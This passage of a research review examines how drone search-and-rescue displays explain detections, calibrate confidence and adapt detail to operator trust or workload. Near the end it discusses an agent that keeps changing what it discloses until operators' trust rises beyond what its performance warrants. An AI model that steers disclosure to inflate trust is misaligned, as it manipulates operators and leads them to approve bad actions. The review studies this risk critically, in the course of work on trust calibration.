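Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, had ten professionals supervise a simulated drone swarm, once with a heat map from a lost-person model and once without. The abstract reports greater trust and lower workload with the heat map. But only one of the 12 trust statements changed significantly (p = 0.015), and 12 independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 46 percent of the time. The researchers did not test the difference in workload. They also told participants to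 pay careful attention over the heat map area, so the two conditions differed in instructions as well as display.

Participants' comments are more useful here. The swarm flew a fixed pattern of parallel lines regardless of what the heat map showed. One professional liked the heat map but wanted to choose a starting point on it and build the route from there. Without that control, the operator could see where the person was most likely to be but could not send the drones there first.

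Experienced planners may also read a map differently from students. Australian search agencies already use rings, and Dacey, Whitsed and Laidlaw (2025) designed the maps in *Visualising Agent-Based Model Outputs to Enhance Decision-Making in Search and Rescue Operations* with this in mind. The maps show the results of simulated walks in the same probability bands as the ring model, but the bands follow the terrain instead of forming circles, which keeps the format familiar and removes the main weakness of rings. The maps colour sections of track for someone likely to have stayed on a trail, and areas for someone likely to have left it. Dacey and colleagues checked the model against real searches in consultation with search officers, but they do not report testing whether planners make better decisions with these maps.

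Wang's informal interview with a search professional gives another reason not to set the amount of detail from student ratings alone. Her prototype could show the missing person's probable location up to 12 hours ahead. Students in a pilot study found this confusing, but the professional wanted it to judge which way the person might be heading. The professional also relied on the terrain map more than any other source, so even a useful overlay would be a nuisance if it covered the ridges and streams.

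## Results when drones explain detections and actions

In the military experiments, explanations helped people choose between plans. There is much less evidence that they help during a flight, and some findings suggest that they can do harm. An operator can study a search map or a proposed flight before the drone takes off. Once several drones are in the air, they send information the operator hasn't requested, and the operator may have only a few seconds to consider each event. For example, one drone may flag a red jacket while another drops to a lower altitude and a third turns back.

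### Why the detector flagged an object

The most direct test took place online in Denmark in May 2023. Eight people finished it: five from the national emergency management agency, one from a search-drone company and two professional drone pilots. All were men, with 0 to 26 years of search-and-rescue experience. Five simulated drones, which the participants did not control, moved across a map, and a pin appeared wherever one detected something. The participants opened each pin, looked at a photograph with a red box around the object, compared it with a description of the missing person, and chose "Mark for Inspection" or "Ignore".

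Detailed alerts contained everything in the brief alerts, plus the type of object (human, clothing or trash), the detector's confidence as a percentage, and the object's colours. The pins were also darker when confidence was higher. Each participant completed four missions of two and a half minutes, using each kind of alert once under low load (15 alerts) and once under high load (35 alerts).

| Average | Brief alerts | Detailed alerts | p |
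|---|---|---|---|
| Response time per alert | 3.8 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 0.738 |
| Workload | 54.2 | 48.5 | 0.063 |
| Objects wrongly ignored | about 23% | about 44% | 0.052 |

The percentages in the last row are approximate because the researchers analysed the square roots of the error rates. Detailed alerts made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or workload, but all eight participants preferred them.

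The last row is the most worrying, because a wrongly ignored object could be the missing person. One possible cause is the confidence figure, which participants rated as the most useful detail. It estimated how likely the detector was to have identified the type of object correctly, so a passing jogger could be labelled "human, 97%" and a jacket in exactly the right colour "clothing, 55%". The researchers suspect that some participants took the figure as the chance that the object was connected to the missing person. They suggest showing how well the object matches the person's description instead, which is closer to what the operator has to decide. They also worry that people will compare the on-screen text with the description and stop looking at the photograph.

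Differences between the photographs may also explain why participants missed more objects with detailed alerts. Each of the four missions had its own set of photographs, and the researchers did not rotate the sets between brief and detailed alerts. Under low load, the photographs with detailed alerts had the lowest average resolution of the four sets (501 × 334 pixels) and those with brief alerts had the highest (612 × 408), so the objects may have been harder to see with detailed alerts.

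The scoring was also partly a matter of opinion. The two researchers each judged all 100 alerts and agreed that 28 deserved inspection and 36 did not. They left the other 36 out of the error rates. Participants were told that every inspection takes people away from other tasks, a point the instructions stressed, which may be why they ignored 77 percent of all alerts. They correctly ignored 92 percent of the alerts that did not deserve inspection, but also ignored 48 percent of those that did.

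### What eight people can show

Because each participant used both kinds of alert, even this small experiment could detect a large, consistent effect. It found that load had such an effect, with people responding in 3.2 seconds when alerts came quickly and 4.3 seconds when they came slowly (p = 0.002).

The study could not show that the detailed alerts made no difference. The published test results imply a 95 percent confidence interval for workload from about 12 points lower with detailed alerts to 0.4 points higher. For response time, the interval is from 0.9 seconds faster to 0.7 seconds slower. For the share of objects wrongly ignored, it ranges from practically no change to an increase from 23 percent to about 72 percent. Detailed alerts could therefore have made the work considerably easier, and could also have led people to wrongly ignore far more objects. If the true reduction in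 workload was as large as the observed one, a study with about 15 participants would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

A test with eight people is more useful for finding faults in a display than for measuring their effects. If even one or two experienced operators misread "97%", designers have a good reason to change the label, but they would need a larger study to learn how often the mistake happens or how many detections are lost because of it.

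### What a confidence of 90 percent should mean

An inaccurate confidence percentage can mislead even an operator who understands what it refers to. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 detections it marks "person, 90%" are people.

Suppose a detector marks 100 shapes as people with 90 percent confidence, but only 60 are people. The detector is overconfident, and an operator who sends a ground team straight to each one will waste 40 trips instead of the expected 10. Now suppose the same detector marks 100 shapes under trees at 20 percent, and 50 are people. Here it is underconfident, which is more dangerous because an operator who ignores these detections will pass over 50 people instead of the expected 20.

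Researchers often summarise such errors as the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). They group detections by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

D-ECE = sum over groups of (share of all detections in the group × |share correct − average confidence|)

Each group in the example has half of the detections and a gap of 0.30, so the D-ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. Comparing only the overall averages would not reveal these gaps, because average confidence across the 200 detections is 55 percent, and 110 of them, also 55 percent, are people.

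A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the detector's raw score by a constant before converting it to a percentage. With a constant of 5.4, the 90 percent in the example becomes 60 percent and the 20 percent becomes 44 percent, both much closer to the truth. The detections keep the same ranking, so the detector is no better at telling a hiker from a boulder, but the operator gets a better idea of how often it fails.

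Rescaling may not be enough for the small, warm shapes in a drone's infrared video, where a person can cover a few tens of pixels or fewer. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) notes that studies of recent detectors for such images have measured their accuracy but not how reliable their confidence scores are. The paper also argues, based on an earlier study by the same team, that the calibration error arises during training and that later rescaling cannot correct it, so its method changes the training.

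Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues reported a much more encouraging result for rescaling in *Multi-Domain Calibration Framework for SAR-XAI* (2025). They applied temperature scaling to rescue images from AI-generated video, simulators and real operations. Average D-ECE fell from 0.927 to 0.136, below the 0.15 that they treat as good enough for use.

But the researchers judged whether each detection was correct using a rule based on file names and frame numbers, not checked labels. In the simulated images, for example, every even-numbered frame counted as positive. A frame's number does not indicate whether a victim is visible in it, so the improvement is not evidence that the confidence figures became more accurate. The starting figures are also hard to explain. If half of the simulated frames are positive, a detector that is always certain should be wrong about half the time, for an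 error near 0.5, yet the reported error was 0.933.

The same work compared several kinds of heat map that mark which parts of an image most influenced the detector. For example, such a map could help an operator see that the detector had reacted to a rock beside the hiker rather than to the hiker. The most concentrated maps were associated with slightly lower calibration error (0.136, against 0.156 for the worst method), but this result depends on the same labels, and the comparison did not involve operators.

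Calibration also covers only the objects that a detector flags. *AegisBench* (2026) tested rescue detectors on degraded images after fixing their confidence thresholds on clear ones, since a team in the field cannot retune the detector during a mission. In low light, none of the three types of detector found anyone in either set of images, and changing the threshold would not have helped. The operator would see a map without alerts, as if the hillside were empty. Planners who logged the usual probability of detection would then wrongly lower their estimate of the probability that the missing person is in that segment. Because there are no detections to explain, the display needs a separate warning that it is too dark for the detector to work.

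### Several drones reporting at once

Drones may also explain their actions, such as a change of course or speed. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested such explanations on a search display for four drones. A brief explanation stated an event and the drone's response, for example that it had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. A detailed one added a box with further information and video frames as evidence.

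In an early trial with 26 students, 83 percent could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. The researchers revised the display and made five recordings of about 90 seconds each. Seventy-eight online crowd workers without drone experience watched one recording each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

When two drones acted at once, 64 percent of the crowd workers understood both events with brief explanations and 48 percent with detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations reduced situation awareness. Their conclusion is plausible, but they report no significance test. Even if 25 people had watched each recording, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from 11 points in favour of detailed explanations to 43 points in favour of brief ones. Median workload was nearly the same, at 86 with brief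 explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones.

The number of events seems to have mattered more than the length of the explanations. Median workload was only 66 and 72.5 in the two recordings with a single event. When one drone reported something, more than 80 percent of crowd workers checked its video or wanted to, but when two did, only about 20 percent looked at both videos. The workers' most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

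Search professionals had similar trouble with the simulated swarm in the study by Ahlskog and colleagues, which also tested a heat map of the missing person's likely location. The display showed frequent messages, including low-battery warnings. When the researchers paused the mission, 60 percent of participants could give the colour of the latest message, but only 20 percent could say what it was. Participants answered 54 percent of all situation awareness questions correctly. These scores combine missions with and without the heat map, so they do not show whether it improved awareness. The researchers also contradict themselves on mental demand, describing the mission with the heat map as slightly more demanding in one place and slightly less in another.

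Participants wanted fewer messages and a log they could scroll back through. They also wanted to be able to act on the warnings. Explaining why a drone is in trouble is not much use if the operator has no suitable way to respond. One participant complained that he could not choose whether a drone with a low battery should fly home or land immediately.

A warning can change where people look even when it gives no reason. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), 21 novices, mostly students, monitored three or six simulated robots covering an area in parallel lines. This was a general monitoring task, not a rescue. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its path, which participants could see on the map. In half of the missions, a warning icon also appeared in a list beside the map, with no reason given for the drift.

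With the icons, participants redirected drifting robots about 2.1 seconds sooner when there were six robots and 1.0 second sooner when there were three. With six robots, the median number of complete stops fell from two to zero. But more than half of the participants said that with warnings they used the map mainly to steer robots back, and one reported losing sight of the other robots while dealing with a warning. The researchers did not test situation awareness, so the evidence for this distraction comes from interviews. Distraction would matter in a search because the map also shows which ground the drones have missed. Several participants suggested putting the warnings on the map, which might keep responses fast without distracting operators.

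Robots in this study sometimes corrected themselves, but 17 of the 21 participants preferred to step in, partly because they could not tell whether a robot would recover. One participant asked for the predicted chance of recovery, which is level 3 information and might have prevented some unnecessary interventions.

### When the drone is wrong

In one of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recordings, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experienced viewers accepted that a person was there. Crowd workers who watched this recording correctly answered 23 percent of the questions about the mission, compared with 62.5 percent for a recording in which a drone correctly reported mist.

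The researchers attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook evidence against it. They conclude that explanations made the bias worse. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every recording included some explanation. Testing it would require a group that saw the same false detection without one. The object may also have been hard to identify, since ten of the 15 comments from crowd workers about difficulty recognising objects in the video concerned this recording. Participants may have accepted the drone's detection because they could not check it themselves.

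Most of the experienced viewers also missed a mistake when something more urgent was on the screen. In one recording, one drone found a real person and another reported mist that was not there. All seven viewers confirmed the person, but only two noticed the false report.

The display left out the detailed explanation when a drone's confidence was high, as it was for the false report of mist. Poor calibration could therefore make such mistakes harder to catch, because the operator would see the least evidence when a drone was confident but wrong.

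### Status, answers and interpretation

None of these drone studies separated information about a drone's status from explanations of its behaviour, but an experiment with a simulated ground robot did. Sixty-one people watched recorded Minecraft footage of a robot searching a partly collapsed building and reported victims and hazards. The robot sometimes stopped, and the participants had to work out why.

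One group had a live map and status icons for faults and hazards such as a low battery, overheating or a gas leak. Another group had a fixed map and could type questions such as "Why are you stopped?", which an experimenter answered in the robot's place. A third group had the live map and icons and could also type questions. The fourth had the fixed map and could ask only about the robot's location.

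The fourth group had significantly lower situation awareness than each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. It also reported a higher workload than the group with icons and the group with both. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.117).

These results give no clear reason to prefer explanations to icons, although the researchers favour explanations in their discussion. The two often supplied the same fact. For example, an operator can learn what has gone wrong from either a yellow "stuck" icon or a reply to "Are you stuck?" The awareness score also partly measured performance, since people earned points for finding victims and identifying faults. Icons are probably better for routine faults because a busy drone operator doesn't have to stop and type a question. Answers would be more useful for events the designers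 did not foresee.

A display can also show interpretations of sensor data. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, gave operators of a ground robot three "semantic indicators", scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity, radiation and interference with the robot's laser sensor. Scattered belongings, for example, raised the score for human activity. Fourteen people took the robot through a mock disaster site once with the indicators and once without, while solving puzzles.

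With the indicators, participants reported lower workload (p = 0.007) and more trust in their own awareness of the situation (p = 0.031), and they switched between manual and autonomous control faster when something changed (p = 0.040). They did not find significantly more victims (p = 0.102), though each site had only two. The researchers called the study exploratory and did not correct for testing 12 measures. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.004, which none of the results would meet.

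A warning sound also played when a score rose, and participants were advised during training to switch to manual control when the situation changed. The faster switching may be due more to the sound and the training than to the scores. Ruan and colleagues excluded a participant who never used the autonomous mode and said she had "zero trust in any robot system", so the results may not apply to sceptical operators.

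Newer systems can describe a scene in ordinary sentences. Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, used a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to interpret a simulated drone mission and prompt the operator. Seven participants monitored the mission with and without this help. With the help, they reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and they rated it highly for trust and clarity.

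This study, like the test of an advising agent for six drones, compared assistance with no assistance rather than different levels of transparency. The lower workload could therefore come from the model doing part of the work. The trust questions were only about the assistant, so the unassisted mission had no trust rating for comparison.

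## Changing the amount of detail during a mission

A search display can change how much detail it shows during a mission. An operator who is new to a flight planner may want markings on the map that explain why it sends the drone low over a wood, but by the fortieth flight those markings may only be clutter. Designers need a rule for when to change the display.

The simplest rule is to let the operator ask for more detail. For example, tapping the proposed flight over Segment 7 could show the separate figures for its three slopes. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to people who monitor teams of agents. The software doesn't have to guess what the operator needs. However, a busy operator may not have time to ask, and one who trusts the planner too much sees no reason to.

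Software can instead adjust the amount of detail to the operator's trust or workload. A trust-based rule adds detail while trust is low and removes it once trust is established. Wang compares this to human teams, which communicate a lot when new and less once the members trust each other. A workload-based rule removes detail when the operator is busy. The two rules can conflict. If an operator doubts the planner while handling three radio calls, the trust-based rule adds detail and the workload-based rule removes it.

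Designers can also set the amount of detail before the mission starts, based on the operator's expertise. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) argues that people who know a task well can often infer an agent's intent from minimal cues, so an adaptive system should assess users' expertise and adjust the amount of detail to match.

### A display that follows trust

Wang tested a trust-based rule in the second experiment of her 2023 dissertation. Thirty-eight people each completed four online missions, in random order, with a simulated drone searching a wilderness for a missing person. Three missions had fixed displays with different amounts of detail, and in the fourth the display changed with the participant's trust.

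A planning agent recommended the drone's altitude. It flew the drone lower where the person was more likely to be and where the ground made objects harder to see. By Wang's formula, doubling the probability halves the altitude. Forest has a difficulty of 3 and open water a difficulty of 1, so the drone flies a third as high over forest if the probability is the same. All three fixed displays showed the same flight path, but they differed in how much they showed of the reasons for its altitude:

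- **Least detail:** the rings of the ring model.
- **Medium detail:** shaded segments and terrain, with colours on the path for the combined effect of probability and terrain.
- **Most detail:** a heat map and terrain, with a coloured path and cones that separately marked the effects of probability, dense wood and open water.

Each mission had seven to nine trials. In each trial, the drone found an object and labelled it as the missing person, a clue or a distractor. The participant could check the label before deciding what the object was. After each trial, they rated how much they trusted the planner's route and height recommendations.

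The adaptive display began with the least detail and followed four rules:

- If trust rises, keep the display as it is.
- If trust is stable, add detail.
- If trust is stable and the display already has the most detail, start removing detail, and stay at the least detail until trust falls.
- If trust falls, reverse direction.

Trust counts as stable if the latest rating is within five points of the average of the last three. In the following invented sequence, every rise is large enough not to count as stable as well:

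| Trial | Display | Trust rating | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Least | 50 | No earlier rating, so no change |
| 2 | Least | 62 | Trust rose, so no change |
| 3 | Least | 62 | Stable (average 58), so adds detail |
| 4 | Medium | 54 | Trust fell, so removes detail |
| 5 | Least | 46 | Trust fell again, so adds detail |
| 6 | Medium | 58 | Trust rose, so no change |
| 7 | Medium | 58 | Stable (average 54), so adds detail |
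| 8 | Most | 70 | Trust rose, so no change |
| 9 | Most | 70 | Stable (average 66), so would start removing detail |

The software reacts to the drop in trial 4 without information about its cause. If the medium display confused the operator, going back to the simpler one makes sense. But if the planner had just sent the drone too high over a forest, the operator was right to trust the planner less, and the software has hidden the terrain markings that would help them judge the next flight.

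The example also ends before the software removes any detail from the most detailed display. The software would do this sooner for an operator whose trust never changed. If it needs three ratings to judge stability, this operator would see the most detail only in trial 5 and the least detail in six of the nine trials. Wang does not report how often participants saw each display, so it is unclear how much less information they saw in the adaptive missions.

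### Points for a quick and accurate search

Participants earned points for correct decisions and lost them for actions that took time. Lower flights cost more but gave the detection agent a better view:

| Altitude | Cost of the flight | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 points | 90% |
| Medium | 20 points | 85% |
| High | 10 points | 80% |

After a detection, participants could accept the label without losing points, lower the drone for 5 points per level, or spend 40 points to send a ground team that always identified the object correctly. Correctly identifying the missing person earned 200 points. Deciding that an object was the missing person also sent a rescue team, which deducted 100 points whether or not the decision was right. Forty percent of the objects were clues, 40 percent were distractors and 20 percent were the missing person.

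These point deductions affect how compliance should be interpreted. Participants lost 20 points for flying high and then dropping two levels for a closer look, and 30 for flying low from the start. If the closer look was as good as the view from a low flight, participants could lose fewer points by overriding the planner's low altitudes, however much they trusted it.

### Trust after the mission and during it

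After each mission, participants answered seven questions about trust and seven about how well they understood the system, all on scales from 1 to 7. The raw TLX measured workload.

| Average | Least detail | Medium detail | Most detail | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the mission | 4.76 | 4.83 | 5.45 | 5.02 |
| Perceived transparency | 5.30 | 5.45 | 5.83 | 5.70 |
| Workload | 2.95 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
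| Accepted the recommended altitude | 79% | 74% | 83% | 81% |
| Accepted the detector's label without a closer look | 46% | 45% | 50% | 43% |

Trust was significantly higher with the most detailed display than with each of the other three, including the adaptive one. The most detailed display scored significantly higher on perceived transparency than the least detailed and medium-detail displays, but not significantly higher than the adaptive one.

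Workload (p = 0.778), both kinds of compliance (p = 0.33 for altitude and 0.19 for labels) and mission scores (p = 0.75) did not differ significantly. The published test implies a 95 percent confidence interval for workload from about 0.2 points lower to 0.1 points higher with the adaptive display than with the most detailed one, so a large saving in effort is unlikely in this task. Wang suggests that the task may not have been demanding enough for a simpler display to help, so the result might differ for an operator with several drones.

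The ratings during the missions are more favourable to the adaptive display. Wang describes the question as having a seven-point scale, but the averages run from 50 to 73, so participants must have used a much wider one, probably up to 100. She averaged the ratings over three phases:

| Momentary trust | Least detail | Medium detail | Most detail | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials 1 to 3 | 52.7 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 56.1 |
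| Trials 4 to 6 | 60.2 | 54.2 | 71.1 | 68.4 |
| Trial 7 onwards | 69.3 | 61.0 | 72.7 | 70.9 |

Another table in the dissertation gives 54.8 instead of 61.0 for the medium display in the last phase, which would mean trust in that condition hardly rose after trial 6. The other figures in the two tables agree more closely.

Trust did not differ significantly between the displays in the first phase. In the second, it was significantly higher with the most detailed display than with the least detailed one, by 11 points, but by the last phase this gap had shrunk to about three points. More detail therefore seems to have helped people trust the planner sooner, but made much less difference to how much they trusted it in the end.

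Momentary trust averaged 65.2 over the whole mission with the adaptive display and 65.7 with the most detailed one, though the test results imply that the true difference could be seven or eight points either way. Even so, the similar averages contrast with the clear gap in trust after the mission.

The momentary question concerned only the route and altitude, while the questions after the mission also covered whether the system interfered with participants' decisions and how confident they were in their own choices. A display that kept changing could have lowered those ratings without affecting trust in the next altitude recommendation. Wang also suggests that the variation may have reduced trust, since a fixed display lets people know what to expect.

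### The trust growth curves

Wang also fitted an S-shaped curve to the momentary ratings for each display, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. The fitted trust at trial *i* is

trust = c / (1 + e^(−a(i − b)))

where *c* is the level at which trust flattens out, *a* is how steeply it rises and *b* is the trial at which it reaches half of *c*.

| Display | Steepness (a) | Halfway trial (b) | Final level (c) | R² |
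|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least detail | 0.31 | 3.48 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Medium detail | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Most detail | 0.85 | 1.74 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 2.11 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

With the most detailed display, fitted trust rises from 0.24 in trial 1 to 0.65 in trial 5, then only to 0.69 by trial 9. With the least detailed display, it rises from 0.30 to 0.59 and then to 0.81 over the same trials, and is still rising when the mission ends, so the final level of 0.96 is an extrapolation.

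Wang concludes that the most detailed fixed display produced the fastest growth and the highest plateau. The parameters do not fully support this, because the medium display has a slightly steeper curve and the least detailed display has the highest final level. Her conclusion matches the plotted curves, which she converted back to the original rating scale.

The curves also fit weakly, accounting for only 3 to 17 percent of the variation in the ratings (R²). Some of the remaining variation must come from people using the scale differently, which would not prevent the curves from describing the average well. But Wang treats the pattern for the least detailed display as a straight line and the others as S-shaped without testing whether one shape fits better than the other.

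Her method may also have exaggerated the plateaus. To compare missions of different lengths, she stretched the shorter ones to nine points. In a seven-trial mission, the last four points came from only three ratings, which makes the end of the curve look flatter than it was. The phase averages are more reliable evidence that detail sped up the growth of trust.

### Why more detail won this time

In the four-map experiment, the most detailed map, which showed trajectories, scored lower on perceived transparency than the heat map. In the second experiment, the most detailed display scored highest, but it used a heat map, so the two results are compatible. The second experiment did not test whether still more detail would reduce trust or understanding.

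Shaded segments did well when students had to assign teams to segments, but here they produced the lowest momentary trust. The drone followed a continuous path unrelated to the segment boundaries, and six participants said this map was confusing. Ten participants liked the rings best for their simplicity, while seven found them the least helpful for understanding the drone's altitude and another seven found them the most helpful.

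The most detailed display also showed more of the reasons for the drone's actions. Its cones showed whether the drone had descended because of dense woodland or because the person was likely to be nearby, which is level 2 information. The rings did not show either reason. The higher trust could therefore come from the explanation rather than the finer map, and an experiment that added the cones to the rings could separate the two effects.

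*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a study of people sharing control with a robot, reports that showing everything the robot believed about the person's goal did not consistently improve coordination or trust. It recommends research on displays that adapt to uncertainty, task complexity and the user's behaviour.

### Estimating trust and workload from behaviour

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tried to infer trust and workload from what participants did instead of asking them. The task was military reconnaissance, not rescue. Participants searched 15 buildings in each mission. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70 percent of the time.

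At low transparency, the robot reported whether it had found gunmen and recommended the armour. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger its sensors indicated, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building. The higher levels added new kinds of information, not just more detail.

The researchers used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the current state is hidden and has to be inferred from evidence. It has four main parts:

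- **States:** trust is low or high, and workload is low or high.
- **Actions:** the robot recommends light or heavy armour, its previous recommendation was right or wrong, and its transparency is low, medium or high. The software can choose only the transparency.
- **Observations:** whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to respond.
- **Reward:** a penalty for the time that a decision costs and another for a slow response.

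The researchers estimated the model's probabilities from 196 people who had used all three transparency levels. In the model, a person with high trust follows the recommendation 97.9 percent of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it 99.7 percent of the time. Response times average about 0.7 seconds when workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high.

Suppose the software puts the chance that a participant's trust is high at 0.80, and the participant then rejects a recommendation. The updated chance is

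(0.80 × 0.021) / (0.80 × 0.021 + 0.20 × 0.997) ≈ 0.08

A single rejection almost reversed the model's estimate of trust, so the hidden trust state is nearly the same as compliance. If an operator rejected a flight only because of new information, the model would probably record a loss of trust.

### What the reward encourages

Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour. Meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second injury penalty, for a total of 23 seconds. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30 percent chance of gunmen, so following it without further information cost an average of

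0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 23 = 9 seconds

People who wore heavy armour instead lost only 7 seconds, while those who rejected the robot's recommendation to wear it lost an average of 17. Someone who always wore heavy armour would therefore have lost less time than someone who always obeyed the robot. The reward does not simply encourage trust, because people who trusted a recommendation of light armour lost a lot of time unless they could check it.

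In the total reward, the decision penalty and the response-time penalty have weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the software never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. With a weight of 0.91 or 0.95 on decisions, it showed them when trust was very likely to be high. In most situations, the thermal images were more likely than the other information to move people from high to low trust, which helped prevent them from following the robot blindly.

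Akash and colleagues tested these policies in two further studies, with 100 and 97 people after exclusions. People made the best decisions with fixed high transparency, but they responded more slowly. On both measures, the adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency. With the policy that used a weight of 0.91, people made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency, but responded more slowly.

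The software could therefore shift the balance between speed and accuracy, but it did not beat the best fixed display on both. When it changed the display may not have mattered, because switching at random between low and high transparency could also have produced results between the two. A fairer comparison would show each person in a control group the sequence of displays that the adaptive software had given someone else. Both groups would then see the same amount of information, and they would differ only in whether the display responded to their own behaviour.

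*Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that control in a search-and-rescue experiment. Sixty people rescued simulated victims with an agent that varied how much of its reasoning it gave. The amount varied at random for one group and depended on estimated trust, workload or performance for the others.

Trust was higher in the groups where the agent adjusted the detail of its explanations to operators' trust (p = 0.041) or workload (p = 0.028) than in the random group. But when the agent gave more reasoning to people who were performing badly, they scored 19.2 on average, compared with 25.0 in the random group (p = 0.025). The researchers think the extra reading slowed people who were already behind. A Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons with the random group would lower the significance threshold to 0.017,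 and none of these three results would meet it. The drop in performance is still a useful warning, because satisfaction with the explanations rose in the same group (p = 0.006).

### Fitting detail to expertise

Setting the amount of detail before the mission avoids having to estimate the operator's state during it. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) tested whether people with different expertise need different explanations. Forty-two people worked with an agent in a simulated search and rescue game, once with brief messages and once with longer ones.

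A brief message stated what the agent had found and what it suggested, such as removing a large rock together. A longer one added whether the agent could do the task alone, how many seconds working together would save and what the agent would do next.

Zhou divided the participants into 14 beginners, 16 intermediates and 12 experts, based on how often they played video games and how well they did in the tutorial. Zhou found no significant difference between these groups in how the longer messages affected workload (p = 0.231), team score (p = 0.409), satisfaction (p = 0.373) or trust (p = 0.084). A difference would be expected if explanations should fit expertise.

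The study provides no evidence that fitting detail to expertise helps, but with 12 to 16 people in each group it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Gaming experience is also a poor substitute for rescue experience, because a good gamer may read and react quickly without knowing where lost hikers tend to go. The agent never made a mistake, so the study could not show whether experts use longer explanations to catch bad advice.

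Participants' preferences offer a little more support for the idea, but the figures conflict. Ten of the 14 beginners preferred the brief messages and none preferred the longer ones. Zhou reports that half of the intermediates and 58 percent of the experts preferred the longer messages, which would be 15 people. Elsewhere in the thesis, Zhou reports that only a sixth of all participants did, which would be seven. Of the 28 people who explained their preference, 12 gave reasons unrelated to the explanations, such as one robot moving faster than the other.

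### Raising trust or calibrating it

Wang's rule uses the operator's ratings but not the planner's reliability, so it would respond to the same ratings in the same way whether the planner was right 90% or 50% of the time. An agent that keeps adjusting what it discloses until trust rises could therefore raise trust beyond what its performance warrants. Operators would then approve more bad flights, even if everything on the display were true.

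Wang's experiment does not show how serious this danger is. The detector was wrong in 10 to 20 percent of cases, but she does not report trust or compliance separately for its correct and incorrect labels. Her adaptive display did not produce more trust than the most detailed fixed one, so there is no sign that switching inflated trust. More disclosure can also lower trust, as the thermal images did. The risk would be greater with software that learned which true facts raised ratings most and showed those first.

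An adaptive display can also aim to lower trust when it is too high. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested software that tries to correct both too much and too little trust. Their participants were members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions, rather than rescuers. A simulated AI assistant gave them advice. After each of 30 problems, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

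Doctors accepted 26 percent of an assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent when it was higher. An adaptive assistant explained why its answer might be right when trust was low and why it might be wrong when trust was high. These explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent and improved decision accuracy by up to 20 percent. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced overreliance.

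These results make trust calibration a realistic target, but the assistant responded to the level of trust without accounting for whether it was justified. If a flight planner is right 98 percent of the time, arguing against its advice whenever trust is high could make operators reject good flights. Srinivasan and Thomason also found that they could not accurately identify when trust was high or low from behaviour alone, which is a problem for any system that cannot keep asking operators how much they trust it.

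A rule for calibration would need to compare the operator's expectations with the agent's record in similar conditions. The software should ask the operator for a specific prediction, such as how many of the next ten flags will be correct, because a trust rating of 80 out of 100 doesn't mean the operator expects the agent to be right 80 percent of the time. The detector in the earlier example is right nine times in ten over snow and five times in ten over forest. If an operator expects eight of the next ten flags to be correct over forest, the display could show recent false alarms among trees. If the operator expects only five over snow, it could show the detector's record there.

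Wang cites a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada in which telling people that they trusted a system too much or too little helped calibrate their trust, especially when it was too high. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, proposes adjusting explanations to operational risk as well as the operator's state. In a search, this could mean showing the evidence for a detection whenever rejecting it would close a segment, even to an operator whose trust seems well calibrated.

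A direct test would compare a fixed display, a display that tries to raise trust and a display that tries to calibrate it, giving operators a reliable planner in some missions and an unreliable one in others. The objection to raising trust would be well founded if the trust-raising display increased trust in both planners while the calibrating display widened the difference in trust between them. The calibrating display would need an accurate reliability figure for each kind of terrain, which it would not have for a forest where nobody has tested the detector.
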